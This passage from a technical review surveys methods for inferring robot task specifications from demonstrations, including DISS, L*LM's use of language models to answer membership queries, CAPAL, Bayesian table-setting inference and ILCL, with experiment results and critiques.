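In the test, the robot was given the rules that it had to recharge and avoid lava, and had to infer the drying rule from five demonstrations. Each candidate combined the given rules with one extra rule from a small grammar of "historically", "once", "since", "and" and "if" over the four colours. The grammar gave 930 candidates, including odd ones such as a rule that the robot should be wet before it enters lava.

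The search took about 95 seconds and calculated 172 random satisfaction rates, 18% of the number that a search through every candidate would need. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues describe this as a 5.5-fold improvement. The learner recovered the drying rule exactly, and "and" was enough to join it to the two known rules. (The grammar as printed cannot produce "yellow ∧ P blue", which is part of the drying rule, so the one they used was presumably slightly different.)

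The search needs the implication graph as an input. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues built the graph with a SAT solver. They acknowledge that this can be slow, since 930 candidates form about 864,000 ordered pairs, but note that the pairs can be checked in parallel, that simple rules of logic would have been enough to find most of the implications, and that the graph can be reused for new dynamics as long as the propositions stay the same.

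A NeurIPS reviewer of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' paper raised the more serious objection that a person has to make the list of candidates, and that performance depends heavily on how they do it. The learner found the drying rule because someone had written a grammar for rules of that form. The reviewer also expected computation to take much longer on realistic tasks. A 5.5-fold saving would not help much with the trillion possible tables of a four-state monitor.

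The shortcut also assumes that every candidate has the same prior probability, so it can fail with a prior that favours short descriptions. It does not apply to the later causal score either, which can favour the looser of two rules that fit the same demonstrations.

### Demonstration Informed Specification Search

The 2021 method, Demonstration Informed Specification Search (DISS), needs no list of candidates and can search among all automata over a given set of colours. It turns the problem into a more familiar one, finding a small automaton that gives the right verdict on a set of labelled traces. Demonstrations don't come with labels, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues have the learner guess them, mostly for traces that nobody has demonstrated. The learner repeats three steps:

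1. It finds a small automaton that agrees with all the labels so far. At the start there are none.
2. A planner calculates how someone attempting that task would behave. The learner looks for a point where the demonstrator's behaviour was surprising and picks a trace that leaves the demonstrated path there.
3. It gives this trace the opposite of the automaton's verdict and adds it to the labels.

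The surprise of a demonstration is −ln Pr(ξ), so improbable behaviour has a high surprise. The learner ranks automata by their energy:

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ · surprise(φ)

The size is the length of the automaton's description, and θ (set to 1 in the experiments) is the weight of the demonstrations. Minimising the energy maximises the probability of the specification under a prior that favours short descriptions.

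### How a relabelled trace helps

In the gridworld demonstration, the robot slips into the water and detours to a brown tile instead of going directly to a charger. Suppose the current candidate is "recharge and avoid lava", and the planner gives the direct route a value of 10 and the detour a value of 9. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the demonstrator takes the detour 27% of the time, and the surprise is 1.31.

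The surprise has a gradient with respect to these values, even though the automaton has none. For a single decision, the surprise's slope with respect to the value of the alternative is the probability of taking that alternative, here 0.73. Lowering the value of the direct route by a small amount therefore reduces the surprise by 0.73 times that amount.

The learner cannot change the value directly, but it can change which traces count as successes. It marks the direct route, which visits blue and then yellow, as a failure. If the next automaton brings the value of the direct route down to 5, the model demonstrator takes the detour 98% of the time and the surprise falls to 0.02. In the paper's own calculation, with 15 steps to plan for, the slope was larger here than at any other point where a trace could leave the demonstration. (The printed formula for choosing the point has a minus sign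 that would favour small slopes, apparently a slip.)

Sometimes the learner has to relabel a failure as a success. Suppose the demonstrator walks beside the water, where the wind could push it in, and the current candidate specification forbids getting wet. The walk looks reckless under that specification, but it is less surprising if a trace in which the demonstrator gets wet, dries off and recharges counts as a success.

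After several rounds, the labels might include these:

| Colours visited | Label |
|---|---|
| yellow | accept |
| blue, brown, yellow | accept |
| blue, yellow | reject |
| blue | reject |
| blue, brown | reject |

No automaton with two states fits all five labels, but one with three states does. Its states are "dry", "wet" and "charged", and a yellow tile has no effect on a wet robot. This automaton is close to the drying rule but more lenient, because a robot that has recharged while wet can still dry off and recharge again. To rule out this automaton, the learner would need another label, rejecting "blue, yellow, brown, yellow".

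A guessed label can be wrong, so the learner must be able to abandon it. DISS uses simulated annealing, a standard search method that sometimes accepts a change for the worse, but does so less often as the search goes on. With the paper's settings, the learner accepts an increase of 10 in energy about 90% of the time at the start and 40% of the time by iteration 90. Every ten iterations, it also returns to an earlier set of labels, usually one that led to low energy.

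### How much faster is DISS?

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues compared DISS with two other searches. One enumerates automata in order of size and may skip those that reject the demonstrations. The other is a random version of DISS that ignores the size of the slope when choosing where to leave the demonstrated path, but still uses the slope's sign.

In the full test, the learner had two complete demonstrations and could propose any automaton over the four colours. In the incremental test, it had one unfinished demonstration but was given in advance the requirements to recharge and avoid lava.

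| Test | DISS | Random version | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full task | 542 seconds | 764 seconds | 617 seconds |
| Incremental | 353 seconds | 464 seconds | 820 seconds |

DISS needed far fewer iterations than the alternatives in both tests. In the incremental test, it found a probable automaton in fewer than 6 iterations. In the full test, its energy dropped sharply at iteration 15, when it inferred that touching lava leads to permanent failure.

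DISS has a smaller advantage in seconds, taking 57% less time than enumeration in the incremental test and only 12% less in the full one. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues report these times in a footnote and argue that iterations are the fairer measure. They say that comparing times would favour DISS, because most of the time went on building a planner for each new automaton and DISS often returned to automata it had already tried. But users still have to wait for the planner, which even a method that needs fewer iterations has to run for every new automaton.

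Both tests used one board, four colours and at most two demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also removed plain tiles from the labelled traces and merged repeated colours, which steers the search away from automata that count steps. In both tests, the best automaton required a wet robot to dry off before recharging but differed from the true one in places the demonstrations barely tested.

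DISS can also go wrong when two actions have the same effect. Suppose a robot in a corner stays where it is whether it tries to move north or west, and the demonstrator chose north. The learner might try to make north look better by labelling the trace with west as a failure. But both actions lead to the same future, so this label can also count against the demonstration. The proposed fix is to treat all actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

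### The difficulty of fitting labelled traces

The first step of DISS, finding a small automaton that fits the labels, is itself hard. *L∗LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) cites two classic results by E. Mark Gold: infinitely many automata fit any finite set of labels, and finding one with the fewest states is NP-hard. Learning temporal logic formulas seems to be NP-hard too. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) cites a 2023 paper by Bordais, Neider and Roy titled *Learning temporal properties is NP-hard*.

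NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and SAT solvers often find small automata quickly. DISS uses a SAT solver to list the 20 smallest automata that fit, then picks one at random, favoring smaller ones.

Errors in the recorded traces make the problem harder. Fahim and colleagues allow for sensors that misreport up to k propositions in each trace. For each recording, the learner considers every trace that could have produced it, and the formula needs to fit only one of them. A 15-step trace with four propositions contains 60 yes-or-no readings, so there are 61 possible traces if at most one reading is wrong and 1,831 if at most two are.

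They tested the method on labelled traces from known formulas. For a heating and cooling system, the rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of four cases, the learner instead found "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", after 6.5 to 27 seconds. In the fourth, it took 73 seconds to find a more complicated formula that was also wrong.

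The simplest formulas in a second test have the same form as the lava and recharge rules. The method returned "not x" instead of "never x" and "x" instead of "eventually x". The returned formulas describe only the first step of a trace. The method looks for the shortest formula that misclassifies no more than a set share of the traces, between 14% and 25% in these tests, and a short formula about the first step can stay within that limit. Fahim and colleagues say their formulas were generally closer to the true ones than those of an existing method, which seems right, but a robot could not safely use them.

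### Asking questions instead

Learning becomes much easier if the learner can ask questions. In 1987 Dana Angluin published an algorithm called L∗, which uses two kinds:

- A membership query asks whether a particular trace is acceptable.
- An equivalence query asks whether a whole automaton is correct. If it isn't, the answer includes a counterexample, a trace that the automaton misjudges.

*Self-Verifying Predicates in Büchi Arithmetic* (2025) states that the running time of L∗ is polynomial in the number of states in the smallest correct automaton and the length of the longest counterexample.

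Much of this power comes from the equivalence queries. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that a finite number of membership answers is generally not enough to identify the full set of acceptable traces. Two automata might agree on every trace queried and differ on a longer one. A demonstrator could probably say whether wading through water and then recharging is acceptable, but few people could look at an automaton and be sure it was right.

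### L∗LM

L∗LM sends the membership queries to a large language model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues imagine someone who tells a robot to recharge and avoid lava but forgets to mention drying off. The language model can supply the rules the person described, and the demonstrations contain evidence for the missing one.

The version that worked best replaces equivalence queries with a technique called candidate elimination:

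1. A SAT solver finds two of the smallest automata that fit the labels so far.
2. The learner picks a trace that one accepts and the other rejects.
3. It asks the language model whether the trace is acceptable.
4. It adds the answer to the labels and repeats until it has used up its allowance of questions.

For example, if the two automata represent "visit brown before yellow" and the drying rule, the learner could ask about a trace that goes straight to yellow, which only the drying rule accepts.

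The model writes out its reasoning before it answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". Software restricts its output to this format, so the learner can always read the answer. In early tests, the model often wrote that it was unsure and then guessed. The learner now ignores an "unsure" answer and tries another question. It also stores every label and never asks about the same trace twice, so the model cannot contradict known examples.

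DISS supplies the rest of the labels. In each iteration, the learner queries the model, finds the smallest automaton that fits all the labels, and passes it to DISS. DISS compares the automaton with the demonstrations and proposes a new label, which also goes into the model's prompt. One prompt listed two accepted and seven rejected sequences, including all five in the table above. The model's answers in that exchange were right, but its explanations usually checked only one of the three rules.

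### Experiments with L∗LM

The main test used two gridworld demonstrations and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, an open model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues varied the number of questions per iteration (0 to 32), whether the description included the drying rule, whether "unsure" was an allowed answer, and whether the learner used candidate elimination or the original L∗.

With no questions, the method is plain DISS, and it never reached an energy as low as the true automaton's within the permitted iterations. The more questions the learner could ask, the lower the final energy tended to be. Many runs found the true automaton, and others found variants almost indistinguishable from it on that board.

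Even when the description contained all three rules, the model's answers were not enough by themselves, and the learner needed 5 to 15 iterations of DISS to find a good automaton. With candidate elimination, leaving the drying rule out of the description made little difference because DISS could compensate with labels based on the demonstrations.

Candidate elimination did at least as well as L∗ in every comparison. L∗ uses queries about traces to fill in its transition table, and many of these queries have little bearing on the task. A wrong answer to one of them can add an unnecessary state to the automaton. L∗ also cannot use "unsure" answers, so the learner counted them as "no".

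Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *L∗LM*, added a test without demonstrations. They described seven simple rules about strings of ones and zeros, known as the Tomita grammars, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo 30 questions about each:

| Grammar | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers out of 30 | 7 | 1 | 30 | 18 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

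The median error rate was 33%. They report that allowing "unsure" reduced the error rate by up to 10%. However, the numbers of right and wrong answers in their results are the same with and without this option. The rate fell only because the option added one to three "unsure" answers for each grammar, which raised the total number of answers. The option did clearly help in the gridworld.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. The experiment still shows why L∗LM needs the demonstrations as a check, since even a perfect reading of the description cannot recover a rule that a person forgot to mention.

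### Errors that repeat

Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer can reduce mistakes, but not when the model usually gets that question wrong. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) explain this in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, the majority of 101 answers is right only about 2% of the time. They found such questions when they asked GPT-4o mini which binary numbers are divisible by 3.

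The CAPAL algorithm relies less on individual answers. To decide whether two beginnings of a trace lead to the same automaton state, it adds the same continuations to both and compares the model's answers. If the state is the same, the correct answers always agree, so a model with a 10% error rate would give different answers for about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of continuations. CAPAL treats the states as different only if the answers differ clearly more often than that.

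Chen and colleagues tested CAPAL with GPT-4o on tasks from a collection of 200 automata with 2 to 50 states, each with a short description in English:

| How the model answered | Wrong answers | Learned exactly by L∗ | Learned exactly by CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7.1% | 25.0% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39.3% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning plus contrasting examples | 4.7% | 53.6% | 82.1% |
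| With a program it wrote beforehand | 1.3% | 67.8% | 92.8% |

Improving how answers were obtained helped at least as much as improving the algorithm. Chen and colleagues' success with programs is surprising, because in the 2025 tests of L∗LM, programs written by the model never led to an adequate automaton. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found that the model judged the trace in question hastily and then concentrated on the code. Chen and colleagues asked for one program per task, from a complete description, so the model did not have to judge a trace at the same time.

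Chen and colleagues criticise L∗LM for giving no guarantee of correctness. CAPAL's guarantee holds with high probability, but it assumes that equivalence queries are always answered correctly. The researchers could easily ensure this in their experiments because they knew the true automaton. For a self-driving car, they suggest that a driving simulator could answer the queries by searching for traces that an automaton misclassifies. When they made the equivalence check miss up to 10% of errors, CAPAL still typically succeeded 80% to 95% of the time on the tasks they tried.

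A simulator can compute what a robot would do, but it can only check whether the result is acceptable if someone has already specified the task. CAPAL does not use demonstrations, so it would not find the drying rule if that rule appeared only in them. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2025) extend the questions differently, combining membership queries with requests to say which of two traces is better.

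## Learning specifications from robot demonstrations

The Berkeley group tested its methods mainly on small gridworlds. Demonstrations for a physical robot are continuous movements, and they reflect the habits of the people who give them. Researchers have tested specification learning on tasks like setting a table, wiping a surface, inserting a peg and mixing drinks. The studies differ greatly in how much of the specification the learner had to infer.

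### Setting a dinner table

In *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2018), Shah, Kamath and colleagues recorded 71 demonstrations in which people set a table with up to eight pieces while keeping their wrists away from a centrepiece. In some arrangements, the dinner plate, small plate and bowl were stacked, so people had to place them in that order. A motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the wrists.

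The learner considers only formulas made of three kinds of rule. The operator U ("until") in the last kind means that its left side holds until its right side becomes true, which has to happen eventually.

| Kind of rule | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to keep | G a | The wrists never get too close to the centrepiece |
| Goal | c ⇒ F b | If this arrangement includes a fork, the fork ends up in its place |
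| Ordering | c ⇒ (¬b₂ U b₁) | The small plate is not in place until the dinner plate is |

The designer supplies the candidate rules and goals, the conditions c and the detectors for every proposition. The learner only has to decide which rules, goals and orderings belong to the task. This template covers the lava and recharge rules from the gridworld, but not the drying rule, because the conditions refer to the first step of the trace and the robot gets wet later. The closest rule the template can express is "brown before yellow".

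A probabilistic program, which makes random choices as it runs, defines the prior. Each run produces one formula, and the formulas it produces more often have a higher prior probability. One of the three versions works like this:

1. Include each candidate rule and goal with probability 0.8.
2. Shuffle the pieces.
3. Go through the shuffled list, starting a new chain after each piece with probability 0.3. Pieces in the same chain must follow that order, and separate chains don't affect each other.

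There are 394,353 ways to arrange eight pieces in chains. Counting every choice of rules and goals, the program can produce about 202 million formulas. A simpler version puts all the pieces in a single chain. A third version allows branches, so one piece can come before several others that have no order among themselves.

The chain program produces the true ordering (dinner plate, small plate, bowl, with everything else free) about once in 47,000 runs. It produces no ordering at all about ten times as often, a difference that the demonstrations have to overcome.

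Shah and colleagues score demonstrations using a substitute for the random satisfaction rate that requires no knowledge of the dynamics. If every combination of true and false for a formula's N rules is equally likely, chance satisfies the whole formula with probability 1/2ᴺ. The learner therefore gives a demonstration that satisfies the formula a weight of 2ᴺ, and one that doesn't a small weight ε. The true ordering counts as three rules, because the dinner plate also has to precede the bowl. Each demonstration that follows this ordering multiplies its score by 8, so two demonstrations are enough to outweigh the tenfold disadvantage in the prior.

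When Shah and colleagues instead gave all satisfied formulas the same weight, the learner favoured simple formulas that specified little of the task. But counting rules is a crude measure of strictness. The rule "never touch the centrepiece" doubles the score with each demonstration even if the centrepiece is out of everyone's reach, so ten demonstrations would multiply the score by 1,024 without ever testing the rule.

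### What 90% similarity means

Shah and colleagues report a similarity of over 90% between the inferred and true specifications. They measure it with the Jaccard index, which is the number of rules that appear in both formulas divided by the number that appear in at least one. For the full table task, the true formula has 12 rules: one about the centrepiece, eight goals and three orderings. Different mistakes would give these scores:

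| Mistake in the learned formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| One unnecessary ordering | 12/13 = 92% |
| One ordering missing | 11/12 = 92% |
| Centrepiece rule missing | 11/12 = 92% |
| Three unnecessary orderings | 12/15 = 80% |

The measure compares lists of rules and does not reflect the consequences of a mistake. A robot that has learned an unnecessary ordering still sets the table correctly, but one that has not learned the centrepiece rule might knock the centrepiece over every time. In the group's later planning experiment, described above, a formula that lacked one ordering led the robot to break the rules in about half of its runs.

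They report the average similarity over all the formulas the learner rates as probable, and the highest similarity among its top five. The second figure is less useful in practice because a user who doesn't know the true formula can't tell which of the five is best.

With the chain prior, the learner identified the true formula in every table test. With the branching prior, it added unnecessary orderings. Even after all 71 demonstrations, its most probable formula required the fork to go down before the spoon, which people had done in all but four demonstrations. Shah and colleagues point out that extra orderings don't cause incorrect behaviour, which is true when the robot has all the pieces at hand. But a robot given the spoon first would have to wait for the fork, and a robot using the formula to judge people's work would reject four of the original demonstrations.

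Even if the demonstrators had no habits and chose at random among the 6,720 valid orders for eight pieces, some unnecessary orderings would appear by chance. On average, about 3.3 would hold in all of the first five demonstrations, 0.6 in the first ten and 0.03 in the first twenty. About twenty varied demonstrations are therefore enough to eliminate nearly all coincidental orderings, but a habit like putting the fork down first can persist through any number of demonstrations by the same people.

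In another experiment, a simulated agent visited points of interest and avoided threats. When three of the five points had to be visited in a fixed order, the true formula was among the learner's top five after 10 or more demonstrations. Inference took about 10 minutes for 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes for 50. The baseline was TempLogIn, which searches through temporal-logic formulas in order of length and also needs examples of unacceptable behaviour. Limited to three clauses, it finished in 33 minutes but found none of the rules. With five clauses, it was still running after 24 hours.

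Shah and colleagues did not run IRL. They cite the argument that extracting a task specification from a learned reward is hard, but they could have compared the resulting behaviour without extracting one.

In the follow-up, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021) let the designer add examples labelled unacceptable. They applied the method to combat-flying exercises with many friendly and hostile aircraft, and report that the model's assessments agreed well with those of an expert acting as mission commander. The labels make learning easier, but someone has to judge each exercise first.

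### Inferring a formula and a cost together

The table-setting learner ignores how much effort a demonstration took, but effort is informative because people rarely take a longer route without a reason. Glen Chou, Necmiye Ozay and Dmitry Berenson used this idea in a method they introduced in 2020 and described more fully in *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (2022). They assume that the demonstrator satisfies the formula while trying to keep some quantity low, such as path length. Fahim and colleagues note that the demonstrations need not reach the lowest possible value.

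The method uses optimality conditions to locate the regions in the formula. Suppose a robot travels from (0, 0) to (10, 0), in metres, along a path that bends at (5, 3). Moving the bend 1 centimetre towards the straight line would shorten the path by about 1 centimetre. If the demonstrator wanted a short path, something must have prevented this, so the edge of a forbidden region probably runs through (5, 3).

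The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this reasoning for any smooth cost c and constraint g(x) ≤ 0:

∇c(x) + λ∇g(x) = 0, λ ≥ 0, λ·g(x) = 0

Here x is the path and λ measures how strongly the constraint pushes against it. At the bend, the cost still has a slope, so λ must be positive for the first condition to hold. The last condition then requires g(x) = 0, so the path touches the edge of the region. A learner can treat the position of the edge as an unknown and solve for it. If the demonstrator kept 20 centimetres away from the edge to be safe, the learner will place the edge 20 centimetres too far out.

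Counterexamples then narrow down the logical structure. For each candidate formula, a planner searches for a path that satisfies it at a lower cost than the demonstration. If there is one, the demonstrator would presumably have taken it had it been allowed, so the true formula must forbid it. The next candidate has to accept the demonstrations and reject this path.

Suppose a wet robot takes 12 steps to reach a charger by way of a brown tile, and the candidate specification is "recharge and avoid lava". The planner finds a direct route of 8 steps, so the learner concludes that going straight from blue to yellow must be against the rules. This inference still works if the demonstrator is imperfect but its route is at most 20% longer than the best permitted one. The best permitted route must then take at least 10 steps, so the 8-step route must be forbidden. If the direct route took 11 steps,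 the learner could not conclude that it was forbidden.

DISS relabels traces similarly, but its labels are guesses that the search can undo. Here, the label follows from the assumption about cost, so it is only as reliable as that assumption.

If the cost function is also unknown, the learner has to infer it together with the formula, and some of the ambiguity of IRL returns. A demonstrator might detour to a brown tile because of a rule, or because walking while wet uses more energy. An alternative path counts as a counterexample only if the cost function gives it a lower cost than the demonstrated path. Demonstrations with different start and goal positions can help, since a single cost function has to explain all of them.

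### Constraint learning as a game

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, also infer rules from the cheaper or more rewarding behaviour that the demonstrator avoided. ILCL stands for inverse logic-constraint learning. The designer supplies the task reward, and two programs take turns:

1. A genetic algorithm searches for a temporal-logic formula that all the demonstrations satisfy and that the robot's earlier behaviour violates as often as possible.
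2. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy to earn a high reward while satisfying this formula.

In the gridworld, a policy based only on the reward might take a shortcut through lava. The first program could rule this out with "never touch lava". If the next policy went through water and straight to a charger, the next formula would have to rule that out too.

The genetic algorithm keeps a population of formulas, swaps parts between them and makes random changes. It needs no template like the one for the table, though it starts from formulas with a single temporal operator. With the 22 measurements in one of the tasks there are 4,004 of these, so the algorithm begins with a sample. A formula's score before a penalty for length is:

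(share of the robot's earlier traces that violate it) × (1 if every demonstration satisfies it, otherwise 0)

Because of the second factor, a single slip onto lava rules out "never touch lava", as in Scobee and Sastry's method.

Reinforcement learning also has to work with feedback that comes only at the end of each episode. Cho and colleagues add the formula's automaton to the state and use robustness to measure how badly a trace violates the formula. They then give each action a penalty equal to the average violation of the recorded traces that contain it.

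They tested ILCL on four simulated tasks and then changed the environment. The navigation tests used a larger workspace with different regions, the wiping test used a wavy surface, and the peg test tilted the hole by up to 90°, compared with 10° in training. For one learned formula per task, they counted how often robots that obeyed it still broke the true rule:

| Task | Demonstrations | Runs that broke the true rule | Reward (expert = 1) |
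|---|---|---|---|
| Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% | 0.83 |
| Visit red, green and blue in order | 20 | 18.5% | 0.69 |
| Press on the surface only between two points | 100 | 0% | 0.97 |
| Keep a peg in contact while inserting it | 100 | 11.2% | 0.95 |

The learned formulas resemble the true ones but can contain loopholes. In the first task, the true rule keeps the robot more than 0.2 units from red at all times. The learned formula sets the distance at 0.205 but uses an "until" operator, so the requirement applies only until the robot reaches green. A robot that starts on green satisfies the formula immediately and may then drive through red. Demonstrations that start elsewhere would never reveal this loophole.

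The table leaves out runs that broke the learned formula. With all runs included, the robots broke the true rule 63.3% of the time in the changed peg task. The gap between this and the 11.2% above suggests that most of the failures came from policies that didn't obey the learned formula, rather than from mistakes in the formula. Cho and colleagues similarly attribute the violations to their training method, which softens the constraint in favour of reward. They add that many violations were small, since a single bad step makes the whole run count as a failure.

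Cho and colleagues compared their method with IRL and imitation learning. Two of the five baselines were hierarchical imitation methods, which switch between several sub-policies, and one of these extended adversarial IRL. The other three learned constraints on single states and actions. In the changed environments, every baseline broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of runs, except the adversarial IRL method on the wiping task, where the robot often got stuck at its starting point.

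The setup of this comparison favoured ILCL. All the methods received the measurements that appear in the true rule, and the imitation methods also received measurements relevant to the reward. But ILCL received the reward itself, while the imitation methods had to learn it. The other three baselines knew the reward but had no memory, so they could not express the rules. The results show that memory matters on these tasks, but not that a logical formula works better than a learned reward with the same memory, such as a reward machine.

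Cho and colleagues also transferred the peg formula from simulation to a real arm, which inserted a peg into holes tilted at −25°, 60° and 90°. Finding a policy for each hole took 4 hours of further training. They report no success rates for these tests.

### Automata with preferences

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025), in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, learn an automaton that also records how often demonstrators chose each transition. Behaviour that people demonstrate more often counts as preferred, which provides some of the ranking that a yes-or-no specification leaves out.

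Their algorithm starts with a tree containing every demonstrated sequence, then merges points that seem to be followed by similar sequences. Suppose the demonstrations are "yellow" and "blue, brown, yellow". The starting point and the point after "blue, brown" can both lead to yellow, so the algorithm may merge them. It also merges the two endings, which produces an automaton with the states "dry", "wet" and "done" that follows the drying rule. If the algorithm then merges "wet" with "dry", the automaton also accepts "blue, yellow", so it no longer follows the drying rule.

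Both outcomes occurred when Watanabe and colleagues used the five gridworld demonstrations from the Berkeley group's 2018 experiment. With the merging parameter α set to 0.4, the automaton required a wet robot to dry off before recharging. It also required the robot to reach a charger one step after leaving a drying tile, because the robot happened to do so in every demonstration that included a drying tile. The Berkeley group's grammar had no operator for "at the next step", so its learner could not make this mistake. With α set to 4, only the requirement to reach a charger remained. Watanabe and colleagues call the choice of α an open problem.

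Their learner took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 95 seconds for the Berkeley group's. It is faster partly because it never calculates what a random agent would do. It also treats every demonstration as a success and accepts only transitions that someone demonstrated, so if nobody steps into water, the automaton forbids water.

The designer can write a safety formula to prevent harmful merges. The algorithm then merges two points only if they correspond to the same state of the formula's automaton. With this restriction, the learner found a small, correct automaton even with α at 4. But the safety formula for the gridworld forbids lava and requires a wet robot to visit a drying tile or stay away from chargers for 10 steps. The designer therefore wrote a version of the drying rule, and the demonstrations only had to supply the goal of reaching a charger.

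In one experiment, a robot arm had to mix a cocktail by pouring two liquors in either order and then a third. The learner was given three demonstrations and a safety requirement that the third liquor not be poured before the other two. The printed formula is weaker, since it forbids pouring the first two only at the step immediately after the third. The demonstrations therefore supplied the goals and the preferred order of the first two liquors, but not the main ordering.

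In another test, the arm learned to build an arch from nine demonstrations: five fast ones, three that took 1.4 times as many actions, and one that took three times as many. The learned automaton had four states, and the arm built the arch the fast way. The method can't fully separate preference from length, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If an uneventful step has probability 0.8, ten of them multiply the sequence's probability by about 0.11, so a longer route counts as less preferred even if the demonstrator didn't mind the extra distance.

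The planner treats everything that moves in the environment as an opponent. It looks for strategies that complete the task whatever the opponent does, and offers the designer several trade-offs between the demonstrator's preferences and the robot's costs. When a vehicle had to catch a moving school of fish and visit a shipwreck, one strategy guaranteed an energy cost of at most 40, and another allowed up to 59 but followed the demonstrator's preferences more closely. The vehicle completed the task in all 1,000 simulated runs against random opponents.

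Watanabe and colleagues criticise IRL for learning rewards that are specific to one environment, but their experiments compare only versions of their own algorithm, except when measuring the time taken on the gridworld.

### Errors in the recordings

These methods rely on accurate propositions. Fahim and colleagues' method allows for sensor errors, but they did not test it on a robot or compare it with IRL. They compared it with Flie, an existing formula learner that allows for wrong labels but not for errors inside a trace.

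The user can also name propositions that the formula must contain. In the heating and cooling test, the user named "air conditioning" and "occupied". All four learned formulas contained these two propositions but left out "hot", which is also part of the true rule.

To separate the effect of this hint from the rest of their method, they also gave it to Flie. Across their two sets of tests, Flie with the hint returned the same formula as their method in 4 of 10 cases, and in two of those it was about 30 times faster. Allowing for sensor errors helped in some of the other cases, but part of the improvement over the original Flie came from the user's hint.

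### How much the demonstrations supplied

The number of demonstrations is misleading without a list of what else the learner received:

| Study and task | Demonstrations | Other information supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, table setting | Up to 71 | Template, candidate rules and detectors |
| Cho and colleagues, peg insertion | 100 | Task reward and relevant measurements |
| Watanabe and colleagues, cocktail | 3 | Propositions and the main ordering |
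| Fahim and colleagues, air conditioning | Labelled traces | Two of the three propositions to use, and a limit on sensor errors |

Three demonstrations were enough for the cocktail task because the designer had already written the most difficult rule. Learning preferences takes far more data than learning rules. For the fish and shipwreck task, Watanabe and colleagues used 1,000 sampled traces, and the learned probabilities were within 0.02 of the true ones. Estimating a probability of 0.15 from 1,000 independent choices gives a standard error of about 0.01, compared with about 0.12 from nine choices. Nine demonstrations may be enough to learn how to build an arch, but they give only a rough estimate of how strongly the demonstrator prefers one way of building it to another.

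The methods also respond differently to a failed demonstration. In Shah and colleagues' method, enough successful demonstrations can outweigh it, since they chose ε so that one failure cancels the support of four successes. In ILCL, a failed demonstration eliminates the true formula. Watanabe and colleagues' algorithm would accept it as a rare but permitted way to do the task, unless the safety formula forbids it. The causal score in the gridworld uses the dynamics to distinguish bad luck from intention, but none of these methods does, so they treat a robot that the wind blows onto lava the same as one that went there on purpose.

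The learned specifications were small, with about a dozen rules for the table and three to five automaton states in Watanabe and colleagues' tests with moving opponents. In those tests, planning took longer than learning. With two opponents, the automaton had four states, but combining it with every possible position produced 39,619 states and about 1.4 million transitions. The planner needed 27 minutes to find the possible compromises. A better method for learning specifications would not shorten planning, because most of the states came from the environment.

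## Checking what was learned

A search returns the specification with the best score, but other specifications may fit the demonstrations just as well. Before a robot acts on the result, the designer needs to check whether it describes the task the demonstrator intended.

### What demonstrations leave open

Suppose a board has three routes to a charger: one through lava, one through water and one over plain tiles. The demonstrator takes the plain route. A specification accepts or rejects each route, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations, four of which accept the plain route. A reward ranks the routes, possibly with ties, which gives 13 rankings. Infinitely many rewards produce each ranking, and six of the rankings put the plain route first or joint first.

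The four specifications include "anything goes", and the six rankings include a three-way tie, which results from a reward of zero everywhere. Demonstrator models that allow for randomness make both unlikely after a few demonstrations, because both predict random behaviour. The remaining candidates differ in how they treat lava and water, which matters as soon as someone blocks the plain route.

If the board has no lava, no number of demonstrations on it can teach the rule "avoid lava". A task with the rule and the same task without it accept the same possible traces, so they have the same likelihood. A prior that favours short descriptions then leads the learner to drop the rule. IRL has the same problem, since any weight for "red", even a positive one, predicts the same behaviour on a board without red tiles.

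The automata that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues found with DISS have gaps of this kind. They differ from the true task mainly in what they accept after the robot has reached a charger. With a planning horizon of 15 steps, reaching the leftmost charger on the board effectively ended the episode, so the demonstrations could not show what should happen next. Many of the alternative automata had exactly the same energy.

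An automaton that stops checking once the robot reaches a charger would accept a run in which the robot recharges and then walks into lava. This mistake is harmless if the robot always stops at the charger, but not on a board where it has to continue.

### Can people read the specification?

The obvious way to check a learned formula is to show it to someone and ask whether it is right. Researchers often give readability as a reason for learning specifications, but *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found little evidence that specifications are readable. It examined 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or made similar claims, none of which had tested this on people other than their own authors.

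They then ran a test with 62 participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. The setting was capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red agents, which stood still. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a board and a signal temporal logic specification, and chose one of three answers:

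- The specification is valid, because every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plans that satisfy it lose.

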